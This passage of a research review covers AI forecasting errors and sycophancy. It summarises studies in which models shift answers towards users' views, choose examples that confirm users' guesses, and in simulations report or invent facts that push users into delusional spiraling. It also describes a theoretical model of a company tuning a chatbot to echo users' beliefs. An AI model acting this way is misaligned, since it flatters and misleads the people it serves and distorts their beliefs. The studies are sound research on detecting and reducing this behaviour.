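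These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so luck may have affected the ranking. The results still suggest that asking a different model gives a better second opinion than asking the same one again, but that a second leading model may add little to the first.

Disagreement is useful only if the other forecaster is also reasonably good. In Wilson's summer results, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. If the weaker bots' errors had been independent, most would have cancelled out in such a large team.

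### Have models' errors spread to human forecasters?

Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had started to adopt the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023 to see whether the crowd had moved towards the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

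The crowd had moved slightly in the models' direction. But it would have done so anyway if the crowd and the models were both close to the truth, since new information tends to move people's forecasts towards what eventually happens. Spiro therefore fitted an equation that separated the two influences:

change in crowd forecast = constant + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

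The second coefficient was statistically significant and the third was not. With a coefficient of 0.023, a forecast from the models that was 50 points above the crowd's earlier one would move the crowd only about 1 point.

This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.023, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073. An effect of 0.073 would have moved the crowd almost 4 points in the same example.

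The timing weakens the test further. In February 2023, ChatGPT had been available for about two months, and none of the models Spiro tested existed yet. Copying from that early ChatGPT would show up in these data only if its forecasts resembled those of the later models. Metaculus forecasters are also less likely than most people to follow a model uncritically, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

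Spiro also asked whether the models and the crowd had similar biases on different subjects. The table shows how much each overestimated, on average, the chance that events would happen.

| Subject | Questions before / after ChatGPT | Models | Crowd before ChatGPT | Crowd after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +8 points | 0 | +2 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7 | +7 | −7 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12 | −2 | +17 |
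| Society | 31 / 15 | +17 | +13 | +3 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +25 | +25 | −8 |

The models' biases correlated at 0.87 with the crowd's biases from before ChatGPT's release and at −0.28 with the crowd's biases from afterwards. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data, and that their main danger is confirming mistakes people already make. Inherited bias is plausible because models learn from what people write, but the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the correlation of 0.87 narrowly misses statistical significance. It falls to 0.55 without technology, which had only 16 questions in the earlier period. Shared outcomes are a problem here too. If few of the technology events happened, both the models and the crowd would look too optimistic about technology.

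Spiro also says that the models share people's base-rate neglect. A forecaster who ignores how rarely dramatic things happen would overestimate their chances, as these models did. But the study only measured the overestimates, which could also have come from a tendency to answer "yes" or a lack of recent news.

Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it then did. Anyone who shared that low estimate and asked a leading AI forecaster for a second opinion that summer would probably have become more confident in it. Some of the experts Alexander consulted, however, don't think AI progress is unusually hard to forecast.

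## Does a model correct a user's mistaken belief or echo it?

Models do both, depending on the model and how the belief comes up. Among flagship models tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 expressed almost the same view whatever the user seemed to think, while GLM-5.2's view moved more than a quarter as far as the user's. Every model went along with users more when the doubtful belief was part of a task. Echoing can also distort how users update their own beliefs, because even someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly can go wrong if a chatbot chooses evidence to suit them.

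### When should a model move towards the user?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what its user appears to believe by more than the evidence warrants. It is hard to measure because the user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a negotiation will end in a deal, and a user who is right about such things 70% of the time expects one. The opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the model should move to 70%. A test that counted every such shift as sycophancy would penalise this correct update.

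Atwell, Heydari and colleagues designed BASIL (2025, revised 2026) to separate the two. They ask a model for the same posterior in three ways. The first, neutral question gives a piece of evidence and asks how probable an outcome is. The second adds that a named person believes in the outcome because of that evidence, and the third replaces the name with "I". Any further shift from the second answer to the third is the extra weight the model gives an opinion because it is the user's.

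They also ask for the model's prior and likelihoods. Suppose its prior for a deal is 40%. The evidence is that both sides are willing to compromise, which the model rates as 60% likely if there will be a deal and 20% likely if there won't. By Bayes' rule, its posterior should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. Suppose it instead answers 55% to the neutral question, 58% when someone called Emma expects a deal, and 65% when the user does. In natural log-odds, Emma's opinion raises the answer by 0.12, and attributing that opinion to the user raises it by another 0.30.

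The last answer is the most sycophantic, but it is only 2 points from the implied 67%, while the neutral answer was 12 points away. The model had updated too little on the evidence, and the user's influence happened to offset most of that error. If the model had started at 75% and moved to 85%, its error would have grown from 8 points to 18.

Atwell and colleagues tested six models on three tasks. The models forecast how conversations would end (for example, in a deal or a personal attack), judged whether actions were moral, and judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable. The last three columns of the table show how the typical error, measured against the implied posterior, changed when the user's opinion was added to the neutral question.

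| Model | Shift for a third party's view (log-odds) | Further shift for the user's view | Error when the neutral answer was too high | Error when it was too low | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | +7 points | −20 points | +6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | +21 | −9 | +4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | +8 | −36 | −3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | +7 | −17 | +2 |
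| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | +10 | −10 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | +3 | −9 | 0 |

Starting from 50%, the user's view would move Claude Haiku 4.5 less than 2 points further than a third party's view would, and Llama 3.2 1B about 26 points further. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 3B had fairly close total shifts, 0.40 and 0.55, but most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was a third party's, while Llama 3.2 3B shifted only when it was the user's.

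We can draw only limited conclusions from the split between high and low answers. Atwell and colleagues describe these as cases where the answer moved towards the user's view. If so, an answer that was already too high had to get worse, and one that was too low had to improve unless it overshot. The improvement also depends on the design, because in most of the prompts the user believed what the evidence supported. A user who believed the opposite would have pushed a model that under-updates even further from its implied posterior. Since that posterior leaves out the user's opinion, BASIL counts even a sensible response to the opinion as error.

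Atwell and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3.2 1B. For BayesSFT, they picked the 200 posteriors per task from the model's own outputs that best fitted Bayes' rule, and trained it to give them for all three wordings. For BayesDPO, they trained it on pairs of posteriors, with the more Bayesian one marked as preferred. Both significantly reduced the error. The extra shift for the user's view fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO.

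But BayesSFT also raised the shift for a third party's view from −0.04 to 0.66. The trained model treated the user much like anyone else, but it gave everyone's opinion more weight than before. When the researchers asked for five estimates instead of one, the total shift was 0.51 for the untrained model, 0.77 after BayesSFT, and 0.34 after BayesDPO.

### Sycophancy or stubbornness?

A model can also avoid sycophancy by never changing its answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on difficult multiple-choice questions that they had already answered correctly, adding a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed this claim more often when it came from the user than from an unspecified third party, and much more often when it came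 from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answer made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that they were trying to please the user.

The researchers then added questions that the models had got wrong, paired with claims that pointed to the right answer. On this mixed set, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Instructions against sycophancy made models less willing to follow both users and credible sources. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported sycophancy. This also made the models less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources.

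Whether a model should switch to a suggested answer depends on how confident it was in its own. Shapira and colleagues recorded whether these four models changed their answers, but not the probabilities they assigned, so the figures don't show whether Opus 5 switches too rarely or Sonnet 5 too often. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 95% probability and the suggested one 3%, which is odds of about 32 to 1, and the source is right 90% of the time. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over nine wrong options, its claim favours the suggested answer over the model's own by 81 to 1, and the model should switch. If half of the mistakes fall on this one tempting option, the ratio is only 18 to 1, and the model should keep its answer.

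In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured smaller changes in the probability a model expresses. They wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe the claim. Two other language models estimated the probability that each prompt and each reply gave the claim. The Pander Score is the slope of the reply's log-odds against the user's, multiplied by 100. If the user's probability rises from 50% to 90%, a model that starts at 50% moves to 65% if its score is 28 and to 82% if its score is 70.

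| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

Users mostly asked about the claim in the conversations, whereas in the instructions they assigned a task that took it for granted. Botas and colleagues kept only the instructions where accuracy clearly mattered, so they didn't penalise a model for writing one side of a debate, for example. All 18 models in the full test scored higher on the instructions than on the conversations.

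One task was to write a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign but corrected the number to match the research.

Botas and colleagues removed prompts that contained new evidence, and a user's opinion on the claims they tested should count as very little evidence, so the correct score is close to zero. But a model that never updated on anything would also score zero, so a low score is a good sign only if the model still responds to evidence.

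### How a Bayesian user can go wrong

A chatbot can mislead a user without stating anything false, just by choosing examples that fit what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen even to a user who applies Bayes' rule correctly.

Suppose a user is trying to work out a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers from 1 to 20. The true rule is "three even numbers", but the user tells a chatbot they suspect "even numbers rising by two", and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. Of the 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, only 8 rise by two. If the user treats 8-10-12 as a random example of the rule, its likelihood is 1/8 under their hypothesis and 1/1,000 under the true rule. The likelihood ratio is 125, enough to raise the probability of the user's hypothesis from 1% to 56%, and a second such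 example would raise it to over 99%.

But if the chatbot picked the example to match the user's guess, it would have been equally likely to pick 8-10-12 under either rule. The correct likelihood ratio is 1, so the user has learned nothing about which rule is true.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. A user picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current probability, tells the chatbot, and receives an example drawn from that hypothesis. For any hypothesis h:

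expected P(h | earlier data and new example) = P(h | earlier data)

This is the martingale property, so users as a group get no closer to the truth, even though each user grows more certain. If the earlier data make a false rule 80% probable and the true one 20%, after many examples about 80% of users will be sure of the false rule and about 20% will be sure of the true one.

We might object that these users aren't ideal Bayesians, because an ideal Bayesian would allow for how the chatbot chooses its examples. They calculate correctly from the wrong likelihoods, like a reader who treats three newspapers that copied one agency report as independent sources. The argument therefore applies to real people only if they take a chatbot's examples at face value.

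### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, and the hidden rule was "three even numbers". GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences. After each sequence, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 different instructions in each of five groups.

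| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Show sequences that contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise the user's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Show sequences that fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and they became more confident. Five times as many people found the rule when they were given random sequences. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group (16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group), but even if all the dropouts had failed, about a quarter of the group would have found the rule.

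Contradicting people's guesses didn't help significantly more of them discover the rule than confirming those guesses did, but it made them much less confident. Their lower confidence was an improvement, since most of them were wrong.

Whether the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic is less clear. People who used the version that praised them found the rule at least as often as those who used the ordinary version, so flattery alone doesn't explain the poor results. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model may have treated a stated guess as a request to verify it. A similar process could explain why people in Ming's pilot study who used a model to check a guess made such poor forecasts. But the puzzle is abstract and has low stakes, and people may respond differently when they care about the answer.

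### Delusional spiraling

During long conversations with chatbots, some people have become convinced of outlandish ideas, such as that they have made a great mathematical discovery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. The researchers used a computer simulation, with no human participants, to study how sycophancy could cause these cases.

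The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion, endorsing the claim with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the claim and a 40% chance of opposing it. An impartial chatbot reports one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whichever fact best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing one if necessary. The user updates on the report using a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and begins the next round.

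Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, which takes 12 more reports for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, this happened by bad luck in less than 1% of conversations. It happened significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of conversations when every reply was sycophantic. A chatbot that made up random reports did less harm at every level, so false information was only part of the problem.

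Preventing the chatbot from making things up helped but did not solve the problem. Each of the two facts has a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If the user endorses the falsehood, a fully sycophantic chatbot will always report a supporting fact when there is one. Once the user is more than 71% sure of the falsehood, the next report is more likely than not to support it, even though every report is true.

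### Does it help to know?

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to infer how sycophantic it is. This user went wrong much less often, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, the user still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easy to spot and the risk fell. Sycophantic chatbots that reported only true facts were harder for this user to detect and did more harm than those that made things up.

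The martingale property limits this remaining risk. The informed user starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely. If every level really were equally common among chatbots, the user would become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over all chatbots. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

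Real users are probably somewhere between the two simulated ones. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic and continued to spiral anyway. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* contains a simple model of people who know about sycophancy but underestimate it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) considers two users with opposing views who each get advice that leans their way:

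change in the gap between them = w × (2 × (actual lean − expected lean) − original gap)

Here w is the weight they give to the advice. If they correctly expect how far the advice leans, it brings them closer together. Suppose one expects rents to rise by 2% and the other by 6%. If the advice to each leans more than 2 points further than they expect, they end up further apart than they started.

Checking answers may not help if people check only the ones that surprise them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers enough more often than others, the company does best with a chatbot that moves some answers towards what users already believe. If users check all answers equally often, it does best with one that exaggerates in the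 other direction.

### Can models correct people?

ChatGPT became less sycophantic between 2024 and 2025, but not much better at disagreeing. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In the ordinary chat interface, flattery, reinforcement of delusions and similar behaviour were three times as intense in GPT-4o as in GPT-5, but GPT-5 still rarely challenged the user's ideas.

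*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) found that chatbots instructed to correct misconceptions about money were effective at changing people's minds, especially when people held the misconceptions strongly. However, discussing a misconception with a chatbot also raised the share of people who came to believe it more strongly, from 10.8% to 27.6%.

Nobody appears to have tested whether current models correct users' mistakes about probability. The best models can easily work out that a positive mammogram means a 7.8% chance of cancer in the standard problem, but we don't know whether they would correct a doctor who believed it was 80%. The Pander Scores suggest that they would be more likely to do so if the doctor asked about the figure than if he or she asked for a letter telling the patient about it. A test should also include users who are right, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet condemned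 a person for an inference that relied on base rates.
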